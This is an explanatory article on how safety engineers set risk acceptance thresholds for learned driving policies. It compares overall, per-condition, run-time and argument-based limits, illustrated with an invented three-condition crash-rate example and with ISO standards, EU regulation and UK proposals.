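# Fixed and adaptive risk acceptance thresholds in the safety assurance of learned autonomous systems

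## What a risk threshold is and what can be fixed or varied

A risk acceptance threshold is the level of remaining risk at which the people responsible for an automated system agree to release it or keep it in service. Makers of driverless cars, drones and mobile robots all need one because engineering cannot eliminate risk. The threshold is hardest to set for a learned policy, a control or driving function whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of written rules. Such a policy may drive well on a dry motorway but badly a kilometre later, where the lanes narrow around a work site. Engineers disagree about whether one threshold can apply in all conditions, or whether it should differ between conditions or even change during operation. Most of the literature concerns automated driving.

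Suppose that a learned driving policy operates in clear weather, in rain and in work zones, and that we know its true crash rate in each, although in practice nobody does. All rates are in crashes per million km.

| Condition | Share of distance | Policy | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 90% | 4 | 9 |
| Rain | 9% | 12 | 18 |
| Work zones | 1% | 60 | 28 |
| Average, weighted by distance | 100% | 5.28 | 10 |

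The policy averages 0.90 × 4 + 0.09 × 12 + 0.01 × 60 = 5.28 crashes per million km. Over 100 million km, a fleet would crash 528 times, compared with 1,000 times for human drivers. In work zones, however, the fleet would crash 60 times, compared with 28 for human drivers, and 11% of its crashes would happen on 1% of its distance. In rain, the policy crashes less often than human drivers do, but its rate of 12 exceeds their overall average of 10.

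The answer depends on what the limit applies to. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of circumstances (roads, weather, speeds, places) for which the makers specified the system. A condition is a part of the ODD, such as rain or a work zone, whose risk can be stated separately. A condition's exposure share is the fraction of operation, by distance or time, that takes place in it. The shares in the example are 90%, 9% and 1%.

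### The process in ISO 21448

Most of this work uses ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (International Organization for Standardization, 2022), as its reference point. The standard covers functions that rely on complex sensors and algorithms to understand surrounding traffic. It defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from insufficient specification or performance in a system that works as built. A separate series, ISO 26262, covers faults such as a broken sensor or a programming error.

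ISO gives the example of an automatic emergency brake that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes on a highway, even though nothing has broken. The weak perception is a functional insufficiency. Whatever made the sign look like a vehicle, perhaps low sun, is the triggering condition, which is a specific condition of a scenario that initiates a system reaction contributing to hazardous behaviour. Whether anyone is harmed depends on the rest of the scene, for instance on whether the driver of a car close behind can stop in time.

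*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) goes through the SOTIF standard clause by clause. The paper comes from the Technical University of Darmstadt and the supplier Continental, which funded the research. Under the standard, developers begin with a specification and a design, and then look for hazards, the potential sources of harm in the vehicle's behaviour. They may drop a hazardous behaviour from the analysis if each hazard arising from it is either controllable in general or harmless. Rarity is not a ground for dropping it, so a hazard peculiar to work zones stays in the analysis however few kilometres they make up. ISO 26262, by contrast, does take rarity into account. In the rating table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan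 and colleagues, 2026), a life-threatening and barely controllable hazard gets the highest integrity level, D, if the situation is common, but only level A if it is very rare.

If risk remains after the safety measures are applied, the developers define acceptance criteria for this residual risk. An acceptance criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk at the level of the whole system. It can be qualitative or numerical. ISO's numerical example, one accident per X km, comes from traffic statistics and leaves X unspecified. Several rationales can support a figure, including positive risk balance, which requires a system to prevent more harm than it causes. Unreasonable risk is risk "judged to be unacceptable in a certain context according to valid societal moral concepts". This wording allows different limits in different contexts but does not specify whether a work zone is a separate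 context.

European law leaves the choice of criterion to the manufacturer. In *Risk Management Core*, Salem, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) quote Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which requires the manufacturer of an automated driving system to define the acceptance criteria, derive validation targets from them and so evaluate the residual risk for the ODD. They add that nobody has specified a reasonable level of risk for systems at SAE level 3 and above, where the system does the driving. The informal yardstick for driver assistance relied on a person at the wheel being able to overrule the system, so it no longer applies at these levels.

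For the emergency brake, Betschinske and colleagues follow ISO's worked example. They divide the yearly distance driven by all vehicles in a market by the yearly number of rear-end collisions, and require that unwarranted braking occur no more often than those collisions do. If the analysis identifies several hazardous behaviours, each goes through the later steps separately. The procedure thus already splits the limit by type of behaviour, but also splitting it by condition is contested.

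To find the causes, developers next look for insufficiencies in the specification and the implementation, and for the triggering conditions that activate them. They then decide whether the function can achieve SOTIF as it stands. If it cannot, they modify it, for example by using a better component or restricting the function, and start again. The makers of the invented policy could bar it from work zones, which would lower its average to 4.7, but it could then no longer use any route with roadworks.

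When no further change seems necessary, the developers draw up a verification and validation strategy, in which they translate the acceptance criterion into one or more validation targets. These are values that tests must reach to support the argument that the system meets the criterion. ISO sorts scenarios into four areas by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. For known hazardous scenarios, the developers verify sensing, planning and actuation, and then the integrated vehicle. For unknown hazardous scenarios, they use exploratory driving and long fleet tests. A review of this work must produce an argument that the system has achieved SOTIF, and the reviewers base their recommendation about release on that argument.

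Monitoring continues on the road, where the manufacturer checks, among other things, whether the estimate of residual risk at release was accurate. ISO added the clause on operation in the 2022 edition, which replaced a 2019 specification.

### What a learned policy changes

ISO says in the introduction to the standard that SOTIF is particularly relevant to machine learning, because of poor perception, weak robustness to varying input and unexpected decisions. But the SOTIF procedure begins with a specification, and a learned policy has no complete written specification. ISO's example of an insufficient specification is one that omits an uncommon road sign. A reviewer can notice this gap by reading the specification of a rule-based function. For a learned policy, training data replace much of the specification, so the reviewer would have to notice that the sign is missing from millions of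 images.

A learned policy's errors then depend on its training data. Work zones are rare in ordinary driving, which is why their exposure share is small and why a policy trained on such driving has seen few of them. One would expect it to do worse there. The invented crash rates follow this pattern, but whether real policies do is an empirical question. Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm describe how such an error could affect a driver-assistance feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable highways. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the feature switches on and the driver lets go when the car needs steering. They trace this possibility to a latent learning problem in a component that the ISO 26262 analysis had placed outside its safety levels. Their analysis is theoretical and assumes that the residual risk exceeds the criterion, so it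 supports the mechanism but does not show how often such errors occur.

A learned policy can also change after testing. Retraining it on more work-zone footage may shift its behaviour in rain too, so the kilometres the old version drove are weak evidence about the new one. A written rule for work zones would be easier to change without affecting other behaviour.

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends ISO 21448 to AI components. It includes clauses on the design of metrics and thresholds and on re-training followed by re-validation and re-approval, but it does not set an acceptable crash rate. ISO leaves hazard and risk analysis to the vehicle-level standards and says it cannot set detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low residual risk because of the range of applications and the speed of technical change.

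Both documents are due for replacement. ISO marked ISO 21448:2022, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality*, for revision in October 2025. Its second edition reached the working-draft stage on 3 July 2026, with the same published scope as the first. ISO marked ISO/PAS 8800 for revision in February 2026. On 7 October 2026 it registered two projects that would cover the same subject in a full International Standard: *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 1*, on definitions and concepts, and *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2*, on general requirements.

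### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who argue over fixed and adaptive thresholds use the word for at least three objects, and part of the disagreement comes from that.

Acceptable harm is a level of risk, such as 10 crashes per million km. It is part of the acceptance criterion, and choosing it means judging how much risk a society should tolerate. Betschinske and colleagues call an average rate of this kind "macroscopic risk" and the risk in a single scene or scenario "microscopic risk". A limit for driving in rain or through work zones falls between the two.

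A validation target concerns tests. For the simplest design, in which the vehicle must complete a set distance without a single event, Betschinske and colleagues give the distance as

τ = −ln(α) / A

where A is the acceptable rate and α is the largest tolerable probability that a system worse than A passes by luck. With A at 10 crashes per million km and α at 5%, the vehicle must drive about 300,000 km without a crash. With α at 1% it must drive about 460,000 km. The acceptable harm is the same in both cases; the testers only want to be surer.

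The two objects can also lead to different verdicts. The invented policy averages 5.28 crashes per million km, well below a limit of 10. But it has only about a 21% chance of driving 300,000 km without a crash, so it would usually fail this test. It would be more likely to pass a longer test that allows a few crashes. If the testers leave work zones out of the route, the policy's true crash rate on the route drops to 4.7 per million km and the test misses its worst condition, so the test drives must cover the scenarios that the system will meet in service.

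The formula also assumes that events occur independently and at a constant average rate. In practice, the data must come in independent units, meaning pieces of recording that each count as one separate draw in a statistical test. A ten-minute pass through one work zone can be cut into 600 one-second clips, but it is much closer to one independent unit than to 600.

An operating threshold is a technical cut-off inside or around the system, such as a noise bound or an uncertainty limit, not a level of risk. For example, in the hands-off feature that Abbaspour and colleagues analyse, the perception software monitors the lane markings and road geometry and permits activation only when its confidence in them is high. Raising the required confidence makes the feature available less often and should make wrongful activation rarer. Data are still needed to estimate the effect on the crash rate.

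Acceptable harm can stay fixed while an operating threshold varies, and sometimes it can stay fixed only if the threshold varies. Suppose a confidence score of 0.9 goes with few perception errors in clear weather and many in rain. A gate that stays at 0.9 then lets the risk rise whenever it rains. To keep the crash rate level, the engineers have to raise the threshold in rain, perhaps to 0.97. An engineer who insists that the limit must never move and a colleague who wants an adaptive gate may therefore not disagree. Salem and colleagues mention a line of research on maintaining a certain level of risk at run time, which appears to use adaptive means to meet a fixed risk target.

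Validation targets can also vary under a fixed acceptance criterion. ISO notes that the definition of these targets depends on target markets and operational scenarios, and that one criterion may need several targets. It attached no such note to the acceptance criterion. Abbaspour and colleagues likewise describe global criteria that developers break down into targets for each class of scenario. Different test targets for rain and clear weather therefore do not prove that a developer accepts different levels of harm.

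The permitted rate of a given misbehaviour can differ between conditions even when the acceptable rate of harm is fixed. Suppose the limit is one rear-end collision per million km in every condition. If, to use invented figures again, one unwarranted braking in ten ends in a collision in dense traffic and one in a thousand does on an empty road, the limit allows 10 such brakings per million km in traffic and 1,000 on the empty road. This is a simple form of a calculation in ISO 21448, which divides the acceptable rate of harm by the probabilities of the steps between the behaviour and the harm. Betschinske and colleagues report a warning that these probabilities can depend on the system, since an automated vehicle influences the situations it gets into.

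### The five positions

Even after these terms are clarified, some disagreement remains about acceptable harm: whose average counts, over which kilometres, and whether the figure may change.

The first position is an overall limit, which caps the risk averaged over the whole ODD, with each condition weighted by its share of exposure. The second is stricter and applies the same limit to each condition separately, such as rain or work zones. The third uses condition-specific limits, which differ between conditions and which developers or regulators set before release. The fourth uses run-time limits, where a limit or an operating threshold can change during operation in response to the current situation. The fifth bases acceptance on a reasoned argument that draws on several criteria, including a crash rate, rather than on a single number.

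The choice of threshold depends on values, but also on how much a learned policy's risk varies between conditions, whether developers can list the conditions that trigger failure, how much evidence each condition needs, and whether a threshold set in one condition holds in another. For example, if the risk hardly varied, almost every system that met an overall limit would also meet the same limit in every condition, so the choice between the two would matter little.

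## One limit on average risk over the whole operating domain

An overall limit applies only to the average over the whole ODD. The invented driving policy averages 5.28 crashes per million km, so it passes if the limit is 10, the average for human drivers. Its poor record in work zones affects the result only by adding 0.6 to the policy's average.

### The case for a single limit

The main argument for an overall limit is that it counts total harm. A broken leg is equally bad whether the crash happens in sunshine or beside a work site, so a rule that aims to reduce injuries should add up all crashes. Suppose a regulator rejects the policy because of its record in work zones, and people drive themselves instead. Over 100 million km, this prevents 32 crashes in work zones but leads to 504 more in clear weather and rain.

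An overall limit also needs the least evidence, because every kilometre the fleet drives contributes to the same estimate. For a separate limit on risk in work zones, only one kilometre in a hundred would count as evidence.

A single average limit is also easy to audit. An auditor needs the number of crashes and the total distance driven, and can compare the resulting rate with national accident statistics. To check a separate limit for rain, the auditor would also have to decide what counts as rain and find out how far the fleet and human drivers each drove in it.

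Another advantage is that the average does not depend on how anyone divides the ODD. If a regulator compares the policy with human drivers in each condition, the policy fails in work zones, where it has 60 crashes per million km and human drivers have 28. But the manufacturer could merge rain and work zones into one condition, where the policy has 16.8 crashes per million km and human drivers have 19. The policy would then pass everywhere without driving any differently. A regulator could also keep subdividing the ODD until the policy fails somewhere. The overall average stays at 5.28 in both cases.

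The average depends on the exposure shares. If the fleet moved to a city with more roadworks but the same ratio of clear weather to rain, the policy's average would exceed 10 once work zones made up about 9.5% of the distance. Human drivers would also crash more often in that city. If developers recalculated the human average for it, the policy's average would stay below the human one until work zones reached about 13.7% of the distance. Whoever sets an overall limit therefore has to specify whether it is fixed or follows the human average wherever the system operates.

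### Where the number comes from

Three of the rationales that ISO 21448 offers for a numerical limit derive it from a level of risk that people already live with. (Another, ALARP, instead asks whether a further reduction in risk is reasonably practicable.)

Positive risk balance requires the system to cause less harm than human drivers do. An ethics commission of the German transport ministry made this a condition for licensing automated vehicles.

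GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "globally at least as good") comes from French railways. It requires a new system to be at least as safe in total as a comparable existing one. "Globally" permits trade-offs, so a new train may be more dangerous at stations if it is safer on the open line by at least as much. Applied to driving, GAMAB is almost by definition a limit on overall risk.

Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) starts from the lowest death rate of any age group, that of older children, and allows a new technology to add only a small fraction of it, usually one death per 100,000 people a year. To convert this yearly limit per person into an hourly one, developers need to know how long people use the system. For someone who spends 300 hours a year in an automated car, the limit is one death per 30 million hours.

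European law also contains a figure of this kind. Regulation (EU) 2022/1426, which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, leaves the acceptance criteria to the manufacturer, but a footnote in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, gives an indicative figure of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation. This is one death per 10 million hours, or one per 500 million km at an average speed of 50 km/h. Manufacturers may use other metrics and methods if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk compared with similar transport services.

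According to 2024 guidance from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), the figure comes from aggregated EU accident data, so it reflects all drivers, including drunk and exhausted ones. But the regulation sets a stricter standard elsewhere. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (Nolte, Brettin et al., 2025) points out that the regulation defines unreasonable risk by comparison with a "competently and carefully driven manual vehicle", without defining risk itself. The JRC acknowledges that the accident data behind the footnote do not take such driving into account. If careful drivers crashed half as often as the average driver, the limit in the three-condition example would be 5 instead of 10, and the policy, at 5.28, would fail.

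The regulation also requires the manufacturer to show that the system does not increase risk compared with manual driving, both overall and for each safety-relevant scenario. If work zones count as such a scenario, the invented policy meets the overall requirement but fails the one for individual scenarios. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation to add rules for automated valet parking but left the footnote and both requirements unchanged.

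### From acceptable harm to a tolerable rate of misbehaviour

A limit on deaths or injuries gives engineers little guidance on how often a car may, for example, brake for no reason. An annex to ISO 21448 contains a calculation that bridges this gap. Putze, Westhofen and colleagues (2023), in *On Quantification for SOTIF Validation of Automated Driving Systems*, set it out and criticise it. It treats the acceptable rate of harm, A, as a product:

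A = R × P_E × P_C × P_S

The tolerable rate of the hazardous behaviour, R, is A divided by the product of P_E, P_C and P_S. P_E is the probability that the behaviour occurs in a situation where it can do harm, P_C is the probability that nobody then brings the situation under control, and P_S is the probability that the outcome is as severe as the harm in question.

The following figures for unwarranted braking are invented.

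| Quantity | Meaning in this case | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | Acceptable rate of serious injuries | 1 per 100 million km |
| P_E | Another car is close behind | 0.1 |
| P_C | Its driver cannot stop in time | 0.05 |
| P_S | The collision causes a serious injury | 0.02 |

The probabilities multiply to 0.0001, so one unwarranted braking in 10,000 seriously injures someone. The tolerable rate of unwarranted braking is therefore 10,000 times the acceptable rate of injury, or one per 10,000 km.

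The last step turns this rate into a validation target. To support the claim with 95% confidence, the car has to drive −ln(0.05) / R, or about 30,000 km, without any unwarranted braking. Testing for injuries directly would require about 300 million km without an injury. The decomposition is used to achieve this reduction in test distance, which depends entirely on the three probabilities.

Putze and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center find three faults in the calculation. The first is that the annex conditions the probability of a severe outcome, P_S, only on the failure to control the situation. That probability also depends on what the car did and where. An emergency stop at 130 km/h leads to worse collisions than brief braking in a queue, so one value of P_S cannot describe both.

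They also object that the formula covers only one hazardous behaviour, although several can lead to the same harm. If a car can injure people by braking or swerving without cause, and each behaviour is allowed all of A, the total can reach twice the acceptable rate. If the two share A equally, the car may brake without cause only once per 20,000 km.

Their third objection is that the annex treats the probabilities as known from field data, when they depend on the system itself. A car that tends to choose busy motorways has other vehicles close behind it more often. If P_E were 0.3 instead of 0.1, the tolerable rate would fall to one unwarranted braking per 30,000 km and the required test distance would triple. A developer who took P_E from ordinary traffic would not notice this. Putze and colleagues conclude that the developer must validate each probability in the calculation, or at least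 justify not doing so.

They propose a sum in place of the single product. For every combination of a triggering condition T, a hazardous behaviour B and a hazardous event E that can lead to the harm H, the developer multiplies the probabilities along the chain and then adds up the results:

P(H) ≤ Σ P(T) × P(B | T) × P(E | B, T) × P(H | E, B, T)

The sum is an upper bound because it counts an injury twice if two chains lead to it. The bound holds only if the developer has identified every chain. The developer has to calculate the risk under each triggering condition and weight it by that condition's probability, much as the three-condition example uses exposure shares. Only the total has to stay below the limit, so a developer can analyse risk by condition and still accept it based on the average.

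### The overall limit at BMW

BMW followed this approach for its first SAE level 3 system, the Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h without the driver having to watch the road. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework behind the system's development and approval. Werling works at BMW, and his co-authors work at two engineering consultancies and the Technical University of Munich. They chose the numbers in the paper to explain the method and warn that they are not always realistic.

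The acceptance criterion is positive risk balance, applied separately to injuries of any severity, to severe or fatal injuries, and to deaths. At each level, the system's rate multiplied by a safety factor greater than 1 must be lower than the rate for human drivers. In one example, a billion hours of manual driving produce 750 slight injuries, 140 severe injuries and 10 deaths, a rate of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for severe or fatal injuries and 10⁻⁸ per hour for deaths. Collisions that other road users cause and the system cannot prevent do not count toward its rate. The comparison is fair only if the human statistics also exclude them.

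The developers then give each hazard scenario a provisional share of the limit. In one scenario, a tree falls between the car and the vehicle ahead. Werling and colleagues estimate from the number of such incidents on German motorways that this happens 6 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour and that one case in ten causes a severe injury. Even if the car never reacts, the risk is 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, or 0.4% of the human rate for severe or fatal injuries, so they accept it without any safety measure.

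In another scenario, the vehicle ahead steers around a car that has stopped partly in the lane. This happens about once every 50 hours. If the automated car did not react, it would always collide, and one collision in ten would be fatal. The developers allow this scenario 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour, a tenth of the human rate. The system may then fail in at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 1 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of encounters, or one in two million. Nobody can stage two million encounters on a test track, so the design uses radar, camera and lidar as three largely independent channels and brakes when at least two of them demand it. In a simpler example with pedestrians, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 of 1,000 people. If their errors are independent, the combined system fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. To support the same estimate by testing only the complete system, the developers would need about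 100,000 successful stops.

These shares are planning tools, not limits for each scenario. During development, engineers may shift part of the allowance from one scenario to another as they learn how well the system performs. They can release the system if the total risk over all scenarios meets the criterion. A good result in another scenario could therefore offset a weak one for stopped cars.

The framework also allows developers to remove a scenario by restricting when and where the product operates. The traffic-jam system in the paper's examples does not operate in rain or at construction sites. The authors note that such restrictions can tighten the limit, because human drivers may also crash less often in the remaining conditions. Excluding work zones lowers the invented policy's average from 5.28 to 4.7 and the human average from 10 to 9.8.

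### The cost of waiting

A stricter limit also delays release, and people die in ordinary traffic in the meantime. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good* (2017), Nidhi Kalra and David Groves estimated how many by comparing a policy of allowing automated vehicles on American roads once they are 10% safer than the average human driver with policies of waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. The system in the three-condition example is 47% safer, so it could be released under the first policy but not the other two.

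The model in RAND's *Estimating the Cost of Waiting for Nearly Perfect Automated Vehicles* compares road deaths over time in 500 scenarios that differ in how the vehicles are introduced, adopted and improved. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save "hundreds of thousands" of lives* reports that early release saved more lives in nearly all conditions over 15 years, and in all of them over 30 years. Waiting led to a similar number of deaths in the long term at best, and to more than half a million additional deaths at worst.

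A 10% advantage cannot explain savings of that size. Crashes killed about 35,000 people on American roads in 2015. If automated vehicles had driven every mile that year and been 10% safer, they would have saved about 3,500 lives, or 105,000 over 30 years. The rest has to come from improvement after release, and the model assumes that vehicles improve sooner if they are on the road sooner. This is plausible because a large fleet encounters more rare situations than a test fleet. But if developers could learn as quickly from simulation and supervised driving, early release would save far fewer lives. Retraining a learned policy on fleet data can also make one condition safer and another more dangerous. The JRC notes that society is less willing to accept crashes by automated vehicles than by conventional ones, and a few shocking crashes could slow adoption enough to cancel the benefit of an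 early start.

The argument is also a reason against delay, but not against restricting where the policy drives. If the invented policy drove in clear weather and rain and people took over in work zones, there would be 496 crashes per 100 million km, compared with 528 if the policy drove everywhere. Where a safe handover is possible, reducing total harm is therefore a reason to restrict the policy, although an overall limit does not require it.

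### Measuring a death rate before release

A limit on deaths is of little use if nobody can tell before release whether a system meets it. RAND's press release *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save hundreds of thousands of lives* (2017) cites earlier research that found road tests would take decades or longer to prove a vehicle safe. A fleet would have to operate for about 30 million hours without a death to support the EU's indicative figure with 95% confidence. This would take 1,500 vehicles, each running 3,000 hours a year, more than six years, and the developers would have to start again if they changed the policy substantially.

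Supporters of an overall limit can reply that separate limits for each condition make the problem worse, because they divide the same few deaths among several estimates. They can also point out that developers do not have to wait for deaths, but can estimate the death rate from more frequent events, such as unwarranted braking or a missed pedestrian. According to the JRC, developers can simulate scenarios and weight each by how often it occurs, replay recorded trips with the current software, or measure how often individual parts of the system fail on the road and combine the results. After release, the fleet's record gradually replaces the estimate.

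These methods produce a number before release, but its accuracy depends on the assumptions behind it. The JRC warns against simply adding up residual risks, because the remaining cases tend to arise in rare and unusual conditions, and recommends combining the calculation with qualitative arguments. In the example with three sensors, the result of 1.1 failures in 100,000 encounters depends on the sensors failing independently. Werling and colleagues call this a first analysis, and their framework examines dependence between the channels at a later stage. If heavy spray also blinded two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the true failure rate would be about 11 in 100,000, ten times the calculated rate.

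## The same limit in every condition

An overall limit lets a low crash rate in clear weather make up for a high one in work zones. Supporters of the same limit in every condition object to this. They would apply the limit of 10 crashes per million km separately to clear weather, rain and work zones, and bar a system from operating in any condition where it exceeded it.

The table applies this limit to the three-condition example. The last column applies a related rule, that the policy must do no worse than human drivers in each condition.

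| Condition | Policy | Human drivers | Limit of 10 in every condition | No worse than human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 4 | 9 | Pass | Pass |
| Rain | 12 | 18 | Fail | Pass |
| Work zones | 60 | 28 | Fail | Fail |

If the limit is 10 in every condition, the policy is allowed to drive only in clear weather. Human drivers would also exceed that limit in rain and in work zones.

### The fairness argument

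The argument for testing each condition separately is that risk falls on particular people in particular places, that those people do not receive the safety gains the system makes elsewhere, and that developers can avoid the risk once they know where it is concentrated. On this view, the system must meet the limit in every condition, however low its average risk is.

In a work zone, the people at risk include the road crew, who stand beside traffic all day. *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) uses the term "risk transfer" for cases where total harm falls but harm to a distinguishable group rises. It lists road workers among such groups, along with children, cyclists and people with restricted mobility.

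It is harder to show that a real fleet has transferred risk in this way. In a second paper, *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Koopman and Widen note that 11 of the 74 robotaxi incidents reported by the San Francisco Fire Department happened around the Tenderloin, a small and disadvantaged district. But the district is also one of the busiest in the country for emergency calls, so fire crews would meet more robotaxis there even if the cars behaved the same way throughout the city.

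The premise about gains made elsewhere is a moral claim about whether a benefit to one person can make up for a risk to another. In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts from the view that everyone has a presumptive right not to be put at risk by others. He allows exceptions, since nobody could drive if the right were absolute, but a larger benefit to other people is not enough to justify one. The risk must be part of an equitable social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

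Whether the invented policy passes this test depends on where a person spends their time. Most people who go through a work zone also travel on clear roads, so they share in the gains. If we treat the crash rates as a rough measure of personal risk, someone who does 1% of their travel in work zones faces about half the risk they would face among human drivers. The advantage disappears once work zones make up about 13.7% of their travel. Few commuters would reach that share, but road workers easily could, which gives them a complaint against the policy that most motorists do not have.

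According to Koopman and Widen, a 2020 ethics report for the European Commission similarly recommends that no category of road user should be at greater risk of harm, even if total harm falls. The German ethics commission of 2017 also opposed sacrificing people who do not benefit from automation, but it was discussing a single unavoidable crash, so its rule gives weaker support to a limit on crash rates across a fleet.

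The premise about avoidability makes the developers' knowledge important. A crash in a work zone may be bad luck if no one has noticed that the policy fails there. Once the developers know of the failure, they can improve the policy or keep it out of work zones, and if they do neither, they have chosen to leave the road crew at risk. Koopman and Widen expect the public to react badly to patterns of loss that a company could have prevented at reasonable cost.

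American regulators already tend to work this way. According to Koopman and Widen, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) usually orders a recall because of a specific dangerous behaviour or design defect, not because a model has a high overall crash rate. A low overall crash rate therefore does little to protect a manufacturer from a recall.

Avoiding a concentration of risk can still increase total harm. Keeping the policy out of work zones lowers the total from 528 crashes per 100 million km only if people can safely take over there. Suppose a safe handover is impossible, so people must drive the whole of any trip that includes a work zone, and such trips make up 10% of the distance. Keeping the policy out would then prevent 32 crashes in work zones but cause about 46 on the rest of those trips, raising the total to about 542. Supporters of an overall limit would let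 the policy drive, while someone who accepts the fairness argument would keep it out despite the 14 additional crashes.

### The case against a net fatality figure

Koopman and Widen's main argument is that a net reduction in road deaths (a positive risk balance) is necessary but not sufficient to justify releasing automated vehicles.

One reason is the shortage of early data on deaths. When they wrote, American roads had about one death per 74 million miles, and each robotaxi company claimed only one to three million miles. In a later essay, *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman argues that no company yet has enough data for a statistically credible conclusion about deaths.

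Other equipment on the car can also make the computer driver look safer in this comparison than it is. Koopman and Widen describe a new car whose automatic emergency brake makes it safer than the average car on the road, because many older cars lack one. Switching on the computer driver could make this car more dangerous but still safer than average. They call this a risk subsidy. They cite Goodall's estimate that early adopters of one automation feature had 11% more crashes with the feature on than with it off.

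Even an accurate net figure would not show who suffers the remaining harm. Koopman uses the term "risk hot spot" for a pattern of incidents with a common characteristic, such as a type of victim, a broken traffic rule or a design weakness. In his hypothetical example, automated cars replace all human drivers in the United States and road deaths fall from about 40,000 a year to 10,000, but every victim is a child in a marked crosswalk in a school zone, hit by a speeding car that has just run a red light. Koopman thinks the public would reject this outcome, even though 30,000 fewer people would die each year.

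The example is persuasive, but readers may be objecting to something other than the concentration of deaths in one condition. The victims are children, the cars break the law, and the makers could presumably fix the fault. If all 10,000 deaths happened on icy bridges instead, with no law broken and no known remedy, many people would probably find the outcome easier to accept.

Another of Koopman's examples better isolates the question of how risk is distributed. In it, robotaxi passengers face no risk of death, but the risk to pedestrians triples. Annual pedestrian deaths in the United States would rise from 7,522, the 2022 figure, to about 22,600, yet total deaths would still fall by more than 40%. Pedestrians who cannot afford a robotaxi would bear the added risk while passengers benefit.

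Much of this case is a prediction about what the public will accept. Koopman and Widen support the prediction with hypothetical outcomes and with real recalls and incidents, but not with measurements of how people weigh concentrated harm against total harm. If the prediction is right, a company has a practical reason to avoid hot spots. A regulator would still need a moral argument, such as Hansson's, to justify accepting more total deaths to prevent them.

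In *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koopman and Widen propose definitions of safety engineering terms that reflect their view. Their definition of risk covers patterns of losses as well as single losses, and accounts for how much the consequences matter to the people affected. They define acceptable safety as satisfying a set of constraints, one of which may be a limit on total risk. A good result on one constraint cannot make up for a failure on another.

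### Rules that protect each condition or group

In June 2026, Families for Safe Streets, an American organisation founded by people whose relatives had died or suffered serious injuries in traffic, turned a similar idea into a numerical rule. Its *Safety First, Always* calls this the "Gain & Guard Rule". The "Gain" would require automated vehicles to reduce the rates of deaths, injuries and crashes at least tenfold compared with human driving before full-scale commercial deployment, averaged over all authorised operating domains and weighted by exposure. The "Guard" would require them to be no worse than human drivers in any single domain. The organisation calls each of these environments an "operational design domain", which corresponds to a condition in the three-condition example.

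The invented policy fails both parts because it is only 1.9 times as safe as human drivers on average and is less safe than they are in work zones. A system that never crashed in clear weather or rain but had 100 crashes per million km in work zones would average one crash per million km, a tenth of the human rate. It would still fail the Guard because it would crash 3.6 times as often as human drivers in work zones.

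In the Streetsblog USA op-ed *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives*, Marco Conner, the organisation's policy counsel, explains that the Guard is meant to stop developers from using very good results in some areas to compensate for unacceptable ones in others. He considers the tenfold requirement achievable because Waymo, the robotaxi operator, claims to be roughly eight to 12 times safer than human drivers, but he adds that the data are limited and need independent verification. The fairness argument supports the Guard but not the tenfold Gain, which reflects the organisation's aim of nearly eliminating road deaths.

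The Center for Auto Safety's *AV Bill of Rights* proposes a similar rule for people instead of places. It would bar from service any vehicle design that increased the probability of injury or death for any of several groups, including emergency crews and construction workers.

The British government has proposed a milder version in its draft statement of safety principles. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the transport secretary to prepare the statement and to have particular regard to it when deciding whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The draft appeared on 17 June 2026 in the Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), and the UK government's *Public invited to have their say on self-driving vehicle safety* (2026) asked for comments by 9 September. Principle 6 is that self-driving vehicles should improve road safety for everyone, which includes "avoiding any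 disproportionate increase in risk to any group of road users".

The word "disproportionate" allows some increase in risk. Elsewhere in the consultation, the Department for Transport states more firmly that overall improvement should not come at the expense of any group's safety. The invented policy would then have to stay out of work zones if it put road workers at greater risk, whereas under the draft principle its makers could argue that the increase is proportionate to the gains.

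The draft contains no numerical limit to settle such a dispute. The department's reasons are that early deployments will be too small for statistically significant results, that safety varies between types of road, and that collision statistics arrive too late to inform a decision about authorisation.

The Department for Transport had asked for evidence in 2025, and its summary of the replies, also titled *Automated vehicles* (2026), shows that many respondents wanted safety to improve for every group of road users, not just on average. Of the 59 who answered a question about including a principle on equality and fairness, 85% were in favour. They were mostly organisations with an interest in the subject, so the figure does not measure public opinion.

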